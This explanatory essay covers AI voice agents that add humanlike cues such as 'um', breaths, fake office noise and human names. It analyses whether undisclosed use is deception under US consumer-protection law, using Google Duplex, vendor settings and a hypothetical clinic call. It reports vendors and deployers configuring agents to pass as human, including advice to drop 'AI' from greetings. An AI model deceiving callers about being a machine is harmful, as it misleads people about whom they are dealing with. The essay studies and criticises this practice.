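# Humanlike cues in AI voice agents and the law of deception

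## What are humanlike cues, and why are they built into voice agents?

An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation by phone. A language model generates the words and a synthetic voice speaks them. Businesses use voice agents to book appointments, answer support questions, call sales leads and negotiate prices. The vendor is the company that builds the software, or the platform on which others configure it. The deployer is the business that uses the agent on its calls. They are often different companies, and a deployer may need to do little more than pick a voice, write some instructions in plain English and turn a few settings on or off.

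Some voice agents have settings that add humanlike cues, which are features of the sound or timing of speech that listeners associate with a human speaker. These settings can make the agent say "um", sigh, murmur "uh-huh" while the caller talks, or play a recording of a busy office behind its voice. The legal question is whether adding these cues without disclosing to the person on the line that the speaker is an AI is deception that the law can punish. The answer depends partly on what the cues are for, and some of their uses serve ordinary engineering purposes.

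### What happens during a call

Most voice agents run several programs in sequence, a design engineers call a cascade. The software first detects that the caller has stopped talking. A speech recognizer turns the caller's words into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Salesforce's research arm, describes this as the design behind the main commercial platforms, including Vapi, Retell AI and Bland.

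Each step adds delay. In one set-up, Qiu and colleagues measured medians of 337 milliseconds for recognition, 337 for the language model's first word and 219 for the synthesizer's first sound. They estimate that the caller waits about 1.6 seconds if each stage must finish before the next begins. Developers therefore overlap the stages, so that the synthesizer speaks the first sentence while the model writes the second. With overlapping stages, the tutorial's agent produced its first sound in 755 milliseconds. That figure understates the caller's wait because it excludes recognition and the 700 milliseconds of silence that the software requires before it treats the caller's turn as over.

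Vapi's documentation page *Core Models* gives an ideal delay of under 500 to 700 milliseconds between the caller's voice and the agent's, but callers can wait much longer. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played the same recorded lines to three agents and timed the gap from the listener's end. The two cascades took a median of 2.6 and 3.1 seconds to give a real answer, and the language model accounted for roughly 0.7 seconds of that. When the agent had to consult another program, for instance to check whether it could offer a certain price, the wait grew by about a second. In the slower cascade, the audio's trip to a cloud server and back added another 0.6 seconds, and in almost a third of its replies the software failed to detect that the speaker had finished and waited through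 2.5 seconds of silence. The test did not include delay from the telephone network.

The third agent ran on GPT-Live, a newer design in which a single model takes in speech and produces speech. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). OpenAI explains that the model needs no separate detector for the end of a turn because it can process incoming speech while it is talking. The agent was still not clearly faster. Its median wait was 2.4 seconds, including about 0.8 seconds for the model to respond and about 1.4 seconds for passage through the network and OpenAI's service.

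People respond much faster. Popoca Moran and colleagues note that, across ten languages, the most common gap between speakers is between 0 and 200 milliseconds. *Wait for It* (2026), a virtual reality study of how people experience delays from AI agents, cites an average of 239 milliseconds for English. A caller may therefore sit through a silence ten times longer than they are used to, with no face to look at and no way of knowing whether the line has dropped.

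### The cues, and who switches them on

The main cues are these:

- Fillers: "Do you have anything on Tuesday or, um, Wednesday?"
- Interjections: "oh", "hm", or a short laugh.
- Breaths: an audible intake of air before a long sentence, or a sigh.
- Varied pauses: a short stop after "um", a longer one before a difficult answer.
- Listening sounds, which linguists call backchannels: "mm-hm" while the caller is still talking.
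- Typing sounds: the click of keys while the agent looks up a booking.
- Ambient noise: faint chatter and ringing phones, as in an office.
- A human name: "Hi, this is Alex."
- A regional accent: an Australian voice for calls to Australian customers.

A name also belongs here because, though verbal, it affects the listener in much the same way as vocal cues do.

Deployers can buy many of these cues ready-made. Retell AI's *Agent Handbook*, a panel of presets, has a switch labeled "Natural Filler Words" that inserts "um", "uh" or "you know" about once every two or three sentences "to make the agent sound more human and conversational". The switch is off by default. Retell AI recommends it for sales and casual conversations but advises against it in medical or legal ones. Listening sounds are also off by default. According to Retell AI's *Add backchannel*, a deployer who enables them can choose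 the words ("okay", "uh-huh", "mhmm") and how often the agent uses them. Another Retell AI setting plays background noise from a coffee shop, a convention hall or a call center "to make experience more realistic", and an expressive mode lets the agent sigh or clear its throat.

Vapi adds the "um" differently. Language models tend to write formal prose, so Vapi runs a second model that makes the text less polished before it reaches the synthesizer, according to its *Orchestration Models*. An answer on the company's support site says this step produces "realistic stutters and pauses". Vapi also has a background-sound setting, which has surprised some customers. In *Background "office" sounds*, a Vapi support thread, a user asks why some of his assistants have office noise in the background and learns where to turn it off. Another user, trying to remove the same noise, complained that "it just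 adds it on its own during call". Deployers therefore don't always knowingly choose the cues, which will complicate the question of who is responsible for them.

Bland's agents also play background sound by default. *Send Call*, Bland's technical reference for placing a call, shows that an agent plays quiet phone static unless the deployer chooses otherwise. The alternatives include an office track with "faint typing, chatter, clicks". Bland says that the contrast between total silence and the agent's speech is jarring, and that a continuous background smooths it out. Larger companies sell similar audio. Google Cloud offers sounds of keyboards, several offices and an air conditioner, and ElevenLabs' *Audio environment* includes an office and a typing loop that only the caller can hear.

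Where there is no switch for these cues, developers write them into the agent's instructions. LiveKit, whose software many voice agents run on, publishes a guide to this called *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic*. An "um" followed by speech at full speed sounds fake, so the guide recommends pausing for 300 milliseconds after it and restarting with "so". It also recommends laughter and a running commentary on lookups ("Ooone second here"). One of its sample prompts includes the line "You make the same kinds of mistakes that normal people make."

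Names and accents are even easier to add. The customer-support template in Vapi's documentation opens with "Hi there, this is Alex from TechSolutions customer support." The template's instructions, which the caller never hears, describe Alex as a voice assistant, but the greeting doesn't. Bland's language setting, which controls both speech and transcription, has separate options for American, British, Australian and New Zealand English.

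### What the cues are for

The most obvious use of humanlike cues is to cover a delay. Agora's *Talking while waiting*, from another supplier of voice-agent software, describes fillers as short phrases that play while the language model is still working, so that callers do not repeat themselves or give up. Similarly, in the test by Popoca Moran and colleagues, GPT-Live began a quarter of its answers with a short sound such as "mm" or "let me check". Its first sound of any kind came almost half a second before that of the faster cascade, but the actual answer came no sooner. There is some evidence that callers benefit. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), fillers improved ratings of response time, though not of the wider experience.

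Cues also help speakers take turns. People usually say "um" to keep their turn and "mm-hm" to let the other person continue. Vapi says its listening sounds encourage callers to go on, but warns that one in the wrong place "can derail a user's statement".

A third use is to make speech easier to follow. A pause before a confirmation number gives the caller time to find a pen. Even an "uh" can carry information. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), a study of speech agents that hesitate, draws on psychological research into how listeners use hesitations to work out what a speaker is referring to. But vendors rarely mention this benefit, and it is hard to see how office noise could provide it.

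The use of humanlike cues that matters most to the law is making listeners believe that a person is speaking. "Sounds more human" can mean that an agent is less tiresome to listen to or that people take it for a human being. Some vendors clearly mean the second. Frontdesk's *Ambient Background Noise*, a product page for an AI receptionist, says the feature adds room sounds and typing "so callers sense a live person is on the line". It suggests the feature to professional offices so that callers feel they have reached a staffed desk. Alibaba Cloud's *Set background sound for calls* is slightly less direct, saying that simulated office or call-center noise "builds trust during calls with an AI agent".

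Most cues do several of these jobs at once. A typing sound, for example, fills a wait, signals to the caller that the agent has not finished, and suggests that a person is typing. Adding pauses may make an agent more pleasant to listen to, and may also remove one of the better signs that it is a machine. *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) found that synthetic speech continues where people stop to think and breathe. Using only the timing of words at the start of a call, its software separated AI speakers from people with a score of 0.952, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Human listeners seem to rely on such signs too, since built-in hesitations led many to mistake AI recordings for people in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026).

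Call centers staffed by humans have had a legitimate reason to let callers hear background noise. Twilio's *Programmable Voice* (2020), a product update from a company that supplies phone services to businesses, describes customers who thought a quiet agent had hung up. Twilio's solution was to let the sound of the agent's surroundings through. A voice agent has no real surroundings, and if the aim is only to show that the call is still connected, Bland's plain static should be enough. The office track also suggests a workplace with people in it.

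Retell AI's presets show how loosely humanlike cues are tied to disclosure. The panel with the filler switch also has a preset called "AI Disclosure When Asked", which makes the agent admit to being a virtual assistant if the caller asks. It is on by default for agents that deployers create in the dashboard, but not for those they create through code. In *Advise*, on the company's forum, the customer gergs.forex complained that most callers hung up on an agent that introduced itself as an "AI assistant". The reply recommended dropping "AI" from the greeting and relying on the preset for callers who asked.

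### Google Duplex

The public argument about humanlike cues in voice agents dates from May 8, 2018, when Google demonstrated a system called Duplex at its annual developer conference. Duplex phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings, and the staff who answered apparently didn't know they were talking to software. Quartz quoted it saying "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd" and later "between 10am and, uh, 12pm". It also said "Mm-hmm", and the audience cheered.

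Leviathan and Matias (2018) wrote in *Google Duplex* that Google's system added "hmm" and "uh" when it joined very different fragments of sound or needed to signal that it was still processing. They also reported that conversations with these hesitations sounded "more familiar and natural" to people in user studies. A single "uh" could hide a join in the audio, fill a delay and make the caller sound human. Some delays were deliberate and imitated the pause a person would need. Duplex could respond in under a tenth of a second after a simple "hello?", but the engineers sometimes found it helpful to slow its response to a really complex sentence.

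Critics objected within days. Fortune (2018) quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying" and said the "ummm" and "aaah" were added "to deceive the human on the other end". BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Google's executives had no clear answer yet on whether such software should have to identify itself. In its original announcement, Google had called transparency important, but it promised to be clear about "the intent of the call", not the nature of the caller. On May 10 Google went further and said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". It would not explain how that would work, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*.

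Google responded to the charge of deception by adding a disclosure and keeping the humanlike cues. By the time reporters could try Duplex themselves, Google planned to have it introduce itself as an automated service, but Duplex still said "um" and "ah." In Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service*, Google's Scott Huffman said, "We're not trying to impersonate people with this," and explained that the hesitations made the conversation more natural and so more likely to succeed. About four in five calls ran without human help at that point, and operators could take over the rest. Duplex later reached Pixel phones and iPhones, according to CX Today's *Making Sense of the 'Near-Human' Google Duplex*.

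### How common the calls are now

Reliable counts of calls from voice agents are hard to find. The nearest figure measures how often an AI answers the phone. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the vendor Observe.AI, found that an AI picked up 6.9% of 1,000 calls placed by the company's own agents. These were mostly call-screening assistants on people's phones.

In May 2026 the ADM+S Centre, an Australian center that researches automated decision-making from outside the industry, described voice systems as "moving quickly from experimental demonstrations into everyday business practice", though it gave no figures. Its article, *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), describes a call that a Brisbane radio host took from a property salesman named "Daniel" shortly before going on air. Daniel did not say at the outset that he was an AI,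 and it took her several minutes to realize. Jean Burgess, the center's associate director, was not surprised, and said AI is "supercharging something that was already happening with endless cold calls".

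## What does the law count as deception?

The main American law against deceiving customers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but doesn't define "deceptive" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) set out what its past cases had in common. Two commissioners dissented, but a federal appeals court cited the statement with approval in 1992, as the FTC lawyer Lesley Fair (2019) notes, and the FTC (2016) repeated the definition almost unchanged in a later policy statement.

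The same conduct may also amount to fraud or break a state consumer-protection law. If a debt collector is responsible, it may also break a federal law on debt collection. It may be "unfair" under Section 5 without being deceptive. The facts of an ordinary car sale can meet some of these tests and fail others.

Suppose Ana pays a dealer $24,000 for a one-year-old car, close to the price of a new one. The car spent that year as a rental. Nobody at the dealership mentions this, because nobody there has read the car's papers. Ana assumes the car had a single private owner. She would have paid no more than $21,000 if she had known it was a rental.

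### The three elements

Under the FTC's 1983 statement, deception has three elements:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

A representation is anything that conveys a claim of fact, even if it isn't a sentence. The FTC considers the impression that a whole advertisement or sale leaves, including its pictures and sounds. A seller's conduct can mislead too. A seller who makes the first contact through deception may break the law even if the customer later learns the truth. In one case, the FTC found deception where encyclopedia salespeople had misrepresented why they were contacting people, even though the customers learned the truth before they bought anything.

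Silence is harder to judge, because sellers don't have to volunteer everything a buyer might like to know. An omission is deceptive when it makes a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation misleading. Ana's dealer would probably fail this test. In *Peacock Buick*, a 1970s case about a dealer who failed to disclose how late-model cars had been used, the FTC held that the circumstances of a sale can mislead buyers. Some buyers who see a late-model car priced close to list will assume that nobody has used it in a way that seriously lowers its value. A seller who doesn't disclose such use may therefore deceive them without saying anything false.

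Whether silence misleads depends on what buyers already believe, and the FTC sometimes needs evidence of that. In another case from the 1970s, it accused a business in Alaska of leading customers to believe that its unmarked craft goods were handmade there by Native people. It later dismissed the complaint because its lawyers hadn't shown that customers assumed this, and the goods alone didn't settle the question.

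The requirement that the consumer be reasonable protects sellers from liability for freak misunderstandings, such as the FTC's old example of a person who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if a claim has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react.

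A fact can be material without affecting a purchase. The FTC based one complaint on inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which could only affect what owners did with a car they already had. The FTC also does not require the consumer's preference to be sensible. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), a case about a faked television demonstration, the Supreme Court held that the falsehood need not concern the product's qualities.

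The FTC often presumes that something is material instead of proving it. It does so for:

- express claims;
- implied claims that the seller intended to make;
- omissions, if the seller knew or should have known that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product;
- claims or omissions that significantly involve health, safety or other matters of concern to a reasonable consumer, and often those about cost or a product's central characteristics.

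A seller can rebut these presumptions with evidence. If none of them applies, the FTC may need a survey, credible testimony or proof that people pay more for a product they believe has the feature. In Ana's case, a dealer should know that buyers care about a rental history, and even without a presumption, the $3,000 price difference would help show that they do.

### Intent and loss

Ana's dealer did not mean to deceive her, but that is no defense under Section 5. The dealer could have broken the law even if she had left without buying. Because the test is whether a practice is *likely* to mislead, the FTC doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone. It doesn't have to prove actual injury either, as Fair explains. The FTC's 1983 statement treats injury and materiality as the same concept, so injury is likely if the truth would probably have led people to choose differently.

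Evidence of intent still helps the FTC a great deal. If a business meant to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable, and it infers that the meaning was material. An internal email about what a sales technique should make customers believe could therefore be strong evidence for two of the three elements.

Knowledge also affects the punishment. The FTC can order a business to stop deceiving people, or ask a court to do so, but Section 5 does not let it fine a business for a first deceptive act. Under the U.S. Code, civil penalties apply only to businesses that violate a final order against them, knowingly break an FTC rule, or knowingly do what the FTC has already ruled unlawful in a contested case against someone else. The text sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, but inflation adjustments have raised it to more than $50,000.

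### How fraud differs

Ana could also sue the dealer for fraud, but she would probably lose. Fraud is a much older claim than deception under Section 5, and the victim has to prove more. Judge Edith Jones (2026) listed the traditional elements in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*. The defendant must have made a false, material representation, either knowing it was false or not knowing whether it was true. The defendant must have intended the victim to act on it, and the victim must have relied on it and been injured as a result. Courts commonly require the reliance to have been reasonable or justified.

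Ana relied on a false belief, and it cost her $3,000. But the dealer didn't know about the rental, so it can't have meant to hide that from her. And silence usually isn't fraud unless the seller had a duty to speak. If the salesman had read the papers and told her the car had belonged to a retired teacher, she would have a strong case.

The parties in *Intuit* disputed how much these differences matter. The FTC had ruled in its own administrative proceedings that Intuit deceived people by advertising TurboTax, its tax software, as "free", when most taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. Intuit argued that only a court could decide such a claim. The FTC replied that deception differs from fraud because deception requires no proof of fraudulent intent or consumer harm. Jones accepted that difference but found that both claims share a "common core", a false material representation.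 The court canceled the FTC's order.

The ruling changes where the FTC can bring some cases but does not change what it has to prove. It covers only deceptive advertising and binds only within the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), according to Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026). The government decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court. In a letter explaining why, the Department of Justice (2026) pointed out that the FTC can still pursue the same claims in federal court.

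### State consumer-protection laws

Ana cannot sue under Section 5, because only the government can enforce it. She would have to rely on her state's consumer-protection law. Every state has such a law, which the state attorney general can enforce and consumers can often sue under. Many of these laws resemble Section 5, and judges borrow from federal cases when they apply them. Matthew Sawchak (2012) writes that North Carolina's law is based on Section 5 and that judges in early decisions expressly told courts to take guidance from it. He also complains that the state's courts have judged unfairness by a list of adjectives whose application they usually can't explain. Applying a state law based on Section 5 may therefore not lead to the same result as applying Section 5 itself.

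Many state laws don't require proof that the seller knew the truth, as fraud does. But a consumer who sues must normally have suffered some loss, and states differ on what is enough. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the consumer must have lost money or property because of the practice. New York's General Business Law lets a person injured by a deceptive practice claim actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, so even a small injury can support a suit.

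Ana overpaid by $3,000, which should be enough to sue in either state. A friend who heard the same sales pitch but bought nothing has lost only time, which would not be enough in California. The attorney general could act against the dealer without finding a customer who had lost anything.

### False statements by debt collectors

Debt-collection law becomes relevant after the sale, if Ana falls behind on her car loan and a collection agency phones her. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans the agency from using "any false, deceptive, or misleading representation or means" to collect the debt. Its examples include falsely implying that someone is a lawyer and threatening action that the collector doesn't intend to take.

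Suppose the agency falsely tells Ana that it has already sued her. It has violated the act even if she pays nothing. She can claim up to $1,000 on top of any actual loss, although a federal court will not hear her case unless the false statement did her some concrete harm. Many courts judge such statements by how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand them, which protects more people than the reasonable-consumer standard does. The agency is generally liable even if it didn't intend to deceive her, but it has a defense if it made a genuine mistake despite having procedures to prevent one.

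The act mainly covers those who collect debts for others. If the dealer had lent Ana the money and phoned her in its own name, it would usually be exempt, though Section 5 and state law could still apply.

### Unfairness

Section 5 also bans *unfair* practices, and a practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The FTC (1980) set out the test in an earlier letter to Congress, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, an injury that meets three conditions:

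- The injury is substantial.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The injury is usually financial, but risks to health and safety also count. A small harm to many people can be substantial. Emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, but the FTC left room for extreme cases where someone could clearly show a tangible injury. It cited the debt-collection law's ban on harassing late-night calls as a comparison.

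Ana's case is weaker under this test than under deception. Her $3,000 loss is substantial, and buyers gain little from the dealer's silence. But if a $40 vehicle-history report would have revealed the rental, the dealer can argue that she could reasonably have avoided the loss. The FTC doesn't expect consumers to take precautions that are too expensive to be practical, such as hiring experts to test every product, but a $40 report isn't that expensive.

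Suppose the salesman tells Ana all about the rental, so he doesn't deceive her. He then takes her old car away to value it and refuses to return it until she signs for the new one. That would probably be unfair. In a real case, a company's servicemen took apart people's furnaces and wouldn't reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services.

A regulator might prefer to allege unfairness when a business has said nothing false, because the regulator then doesn't have to identify a misleading claim or prove what consumers believed. The FTC's 1983 statement says that an omission that isn't deceptive may still be unfair, and gives home insulation as an example. The FTC had required advertisers to disclose a standard measure of how well their insulation worked, whether or not they had made a misleading claim. Without that measure, buyers could not reasonably avoid choosing badly.

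The FTC has applied the same reasoning to loan contracts, restricting some terms that let creditors take a borrower's wages without first going to court. Challengers argued that the FTC could do this only if the seller had used deceit or coercion or had failed to disclose important information, but the D.C. Circuit (1985) upheld the rule.

In return, the FTC has to prove more about injury in an unfairness case. In a deception case, it can infer that injury is likely because the false claim was material. In an unfairness case, it has to show that the injury is substantial and weigh it against the benefits of the practice. It also considers the cost of any remedy.

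Congress insisted on this because the FTC had used unfairness in the 1970s to attack what it saw as violations of public policy, which an account published by the FTC (2003) calls a misuse of the power. When the agency proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978, the *Washington Post* warned that it would become "a great national nanny", according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). The article's headline applies the same label to the FTC's work on AI, on which the agency proposed a policy statement in July 2026. The FTC had almost stopped using unfairness by the 1990s, but later revived it against practices that caused substantial injury.

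The 1994 amendment allows the FTC to consider established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding. A state law requiring businesses to disclose a particular fact might therefore strengthen an unfairness case against a business that didn't disclose it, but the FTC would still have to prove the injury.

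## Can a filler word or an office hum be a false statement?

A voice agent that says "I'm a real person" makes a false statement, and a regulator would need no theory to show it. An "um" is harder, because it has no dictionary meaning that could be true or false, and the hum of an office isn't even speech. The argument that these sounds can still be false runs as follows:

- Sounds can convey claims of fact.
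- Fillers, breaths and office noise convey that a person is speaking.
- No person is speaking.
- Whoever adds the sounds therefore makes a false representation.

Sounds can readily count as claims under the law of deception. A dealer who hid a speaker under the hood of a car with a dead engine and played a recording of a healthy one would deceive buyers without saying a word. Most actual cases concern pictures. Hartzog (2015), in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, recalls that the FTC accused Campbell's of putting marbles at the bottom of a soup bowl to make the soup seem to contain more vegetables. The FTC also objected to a commercial in which a monster truck crushed every car except a Volvo, because the Volvo had a reinforced frame and the other cars had weakened roofs.

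An "um" less obviously conveys "a person is speaking", since it can also mean "I haven't finished" or "I'm not sure". Language Log's *World disfluencies* quotes the writer Lance Ulanoff, who thought Duplex's first "um" made him realize he was hearing something extraordinary. He knew Duplex was software, so the "um" didn't deceive him, but he clearly heard it as a human sound.

In *The conversational action test*, Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) compared Duplex's published calls with similar calls between people. They argue that anyone who picks up a phone may reasonably assume that a human is on the line, and that software may still pass as human more because of this assumption than because of its technical quality. If listeners already believe the caller is human before they hear an "um", it is harder to argue that the "um" adds anything.

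A well-placed filler word probably protects the listener's belief that they are talking to a person, since a long silence or an oddly fluent sentence might otherwise make them wonder. The FTC considers the impression that the whole call leaves, so it doesn't need to show that one sound created the belief on its own.

Whether a cue is false also depends on what the listener takes it to mean. "Um" meaning "wait, there's more" is true while the language model is still writing. A typing sound during a lookup is true if it means the agent is checking something and false if it means someone is at a keyboard. Deployers can't just choose the innocent meaning, because a seller is liable if consumers could reasonably take a false one. In the booking calls that Google's human operators handled, cues suggesting that a person was on the line were true.

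### The fake sandpaper

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, in which Chief Justice Earl Warren (1965) described three television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. To prove the cream's power, the announcer said, "we put it right from the can onto this tough, dry sandpaper." A razor then shaved the surface clean, but the surface was plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper of that kind needed to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved, and on the television of the time it would have looked like plain colored paper.

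By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer disputed that it had misled viewers about how fast the cream worked. The Court held that the fake demonstration was deceptive even if the cream could shave sandpaper and Colgate had honestly tested it. The commercials conveyed that the cream could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that viewers were seeing the experiment for themselves. Colgate denied making the last claim, but the Court let the FTC infer it from the commercials alone.

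Much of this applies to voice agents. A patient who hears "um" and typing seems to have heard a person for himself, just as viewers seemed to have seen sandpaper. The FTC could also infer what the call conveys from a recording, without a survey, as long as the inference was reasonable.

The Court's account of why sellers do this fits even better. It compared Colgate to sellers who hide that goods are reprocessed or lie about their line of business. Such sellers use a misrepresentation to break what they see as an annoying or irrational habit of the public, and they expect buyers to be satisfied afterward. The Court was willing to assume that the product was good, but it still did not allow the misrepresentation.

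Quartz explained that Duplex had to sound natural because a restaurant would probably hang up on an obvious robot. Albert and colleagues report that once Duplex began introducing itself, businesses apparently started to ignore its calls as spam. A deployer may sincerely believe that a booking is the same whether a person or a machine makes it. Under *Colgate-Palmolive*, that belief doesn't justify faking a human caller to get around people's habit of hanging up on machines.

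Arguing that disclosure ruins the call would not help either. Colgate argued that it would be impractical to tell viewers they weren't watching a real test. Warren replied that if television couldn't show simulated demonstrations truthfully, it wasn't suited to that type of commercial.

But the precedent has a limit. Warren explained that the FTC's order did not cover a commercial in which happy actors eat mashed potato that looks like ice cream, because the potato is only scenery. If the commercial invited viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves, the potato would be false proof, like the plexiglass.

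A deployer would compare fillers to the mashed potato that stands in for ice cream in a commercial, because its agent doesn't invite anyone to listen closely and decide whether it is human. Colgate's announcer also said the word "sandpaper", whereas a voice agent may never say anything about what it is. These differences are real, so *Colgate-Palmolive* doesn't settle the matter. But the mashed potato represents a product the viewer can later buy and taste, while the patient is having a conversation with the prop itself. Warren was also describing what one order covered, so he didn't rule that every prop outside it was lawful.

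### When silence is a claim

A deployer's simplest defense is that it made no claim and only failed to mention that the voice was software. The main authority on silence is the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), which concerned tractors. If a driver loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, gasoline could shoot out of the tank and catch fire. The company knew of the danger for years before it warned owners effectively.

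The FTC's opinion treats some silences as deceptive. A half-truth misleads because of what it leaves out. For example, sellers of baldness cures didn't say that most baldness is hereditary and can't be treated. Silence can also imply something false because of how a product looks or how the sale takes place. The FTC had upheld charges against a company that didn't disclose that its simulated wood was made of paper, and against sellers of used goods that looked new.

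In a pure omission, by contrast, the seller says nothing about a subject, and the circumstances don't give the silence any meaning. Buyers may still be mistaken, but they already held the mistaken belief. The FTC doesn't treat this as deception, for two reasons. First, buyers can be wrong about almost anything (one of the opinion's examples is a canning company's policy on trade with Chile), and correcting every possible error would fill an advertisement with disclaimers. Second, a pure omission doesn't usually reflect a deliberate act, so the FTC can't presume that forcing a disclosure would do more good than harm.

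International Harvester's silence was a pure omission. By offering its tractors for sale, the company implied that they were reasonably safe, and they were. The FTC knew of only twelve people hurt in this way among about 1.3 million tractors over 40 years. It still found the silence unfair, because the injuries were terrible and a warning would have cost little by comparison.

Neither of the FTC's reasons for tolerating pure omissions gives much protection to a company that adds humanlike cues. A few words, such as "I'm an automated assistant", would correct the mistake without burying other information. The cues are also deliberate, because somebody chose a recording of ringing phones and mixed it into the call. A deployer that never noticed the default setting can say that the vendor made this choice, but adding the sound is still not a pure omission.

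Humanlike cues most resemble the paper that looked like wood. Its appearance was enough to mislead, even without the word "wood" printed on it. The comparison is also useful because people may like printed wood grain for its own sake, yet the product was no less misleading to a buyer who thought it was wood.

### One call in four versions

Suppose a for-profit clinic (the FTC has no authority over nonprofits, as Hartzog notes) has to move an appointment, and its voice agent phones a patient named Ben. The agent says, "Hello, I'm calling from Westfield Clinic about your appointment on Thursday. Dr. Shah is away that day. Could you come on Friday at ten?" Every word is accurate, and nothing in the call indicates that the speaker is an AI.

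In the plainest version, the agent has a natural voice and no added cues, and Ben probably assumes that a person is calling. The clinic can call this a pure omission, because Ben would assume the same about any call. The FTC might answer that a voice modeled on human speech is like paper modeled on wood. But people hear natural synthetic voices giving directions in their cars and reading phone menus without concluding that someone is there. So the voice alone is weak evidence of a claim, and the FTC might need to show what patients infer from it. This version probably doesn't contain a false representation.

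The clinic now turns on fillers and pauses. The agent takes an audible breath and says, "Could you come on, um, Friday at ten?" It had the Friday appointment ready before it dialed, so the "um" falsely suggests that the speaker is searching for the right day, as a receptionist might while looking at a calendar. Ben asks about Monday instead, and the agent says "um, let me see" while it consults the booking system. This filler accurately conveys what matters most to Ben, which is that the agent is checking and he should wait. A single call can therefore contain both a misleading hesitation and a mostly honest one. The FTC would judge them together, and it would have a reasonable case, though not an easy one.

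In the next version, Ben also hears a keyboard, a ringing phone and two people talking in the background. These sounds suggest something about place as well as about the speaker, namely that the caller is sitting in a room where other people work. Westfield may well have a busy front desk, but the agent isn't there and the sounds weren't recorded there. Ben may also infer other things, such as that a colleague is close enough to answer a question the caller can't.

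A recorded office hum is easier to call false than a filler word. Whether the speaker is in an office is an ordinary fact that a regulator can prove without a theory of what hesitations mean. The hum also has few innocent meanings, since it doesn't help a speaker keep their turn in a conversation the way "um" does.

Finally, the agent opens with "Hi, this is Emily at the front desk." Ben would reasonably understand that a woman named Emily works at the clinic's reception and is speaking to him, and the background noise supports that impression. None of this is true, and the clinic would have to defend it as an express statement. The clinic could argue that Emily is just its name for the software, and a name alone can be harmless, since nobody thinks that Alexa is a woman in an office. But "at the front desk" also gives Emily a job and a location.

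If the plainest version is a pure omission, the clinic could still face a charge of unfairness, as International Harvester did. *The Luring Test*, an FTC staff post about AI and consumer trust, says that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it makes people act against their own goals. To prove unfairness, though, the FTC would have to show a substantial injury, which would be hard to do over a rescheduled appointment.

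### Three accounts of deceptive machines

Hartzog was writing about machines that pass for people well before voice agents became common. He calls robots that lie "decepticons", and he includes software. He describes two automated Twitter accounts that seemed to threaten each other so convincingly that police went to their designer's house. Not all deception is actionable, he writes, because commerce has always had room for some inaccuracy, and a robot that misleads people may be doing no more than a salesperson who adapts to the customer. He thinks the FTC's existing test can separate the harmless cases from the others, mainly by whether the deception is material. His account therefore leaves open what an "um" means.

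Leong and Selinger (2019) start instead with the design. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, they write about "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of humanlike features to mislead people about a machine. They build on an article by Margot Kaminski and others, who imagined a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. People react to humanlike features automatically and expect humanlike limits to come with them, so they relax when they see the robot's eyes turn away.

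Breaths and fillers could work the same way on the phone. A caller who hears hesitation may expect the other party to forget things or get tired, and so may speak more freely than they would to software that can keep and analyze every word. That would be worse than a mistaken belief about who is talking, but it would depend on what the software does with the call, so the "um" alone doesn't establish it.

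Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that critics of dishonest anthropomorphism have mixed up different things. In his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal and serves some ulterior end, whether the robot's own or a third party's. He then sorts deception by its subject:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot.
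- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that it has.

The office noise on Ben's call is external state deception, because it concerns a room. Danaher says the rules for people should apply to this kind of deception. A human caller working from home who played office noise to seem more official would also be misleading Ben, so using a machine does not excuse the clinic. Leong and Selinger worry about a machine that hides what it can do. This is hidden state deception, which Danaher regards as the most serious kind and calls a form of betrayal.

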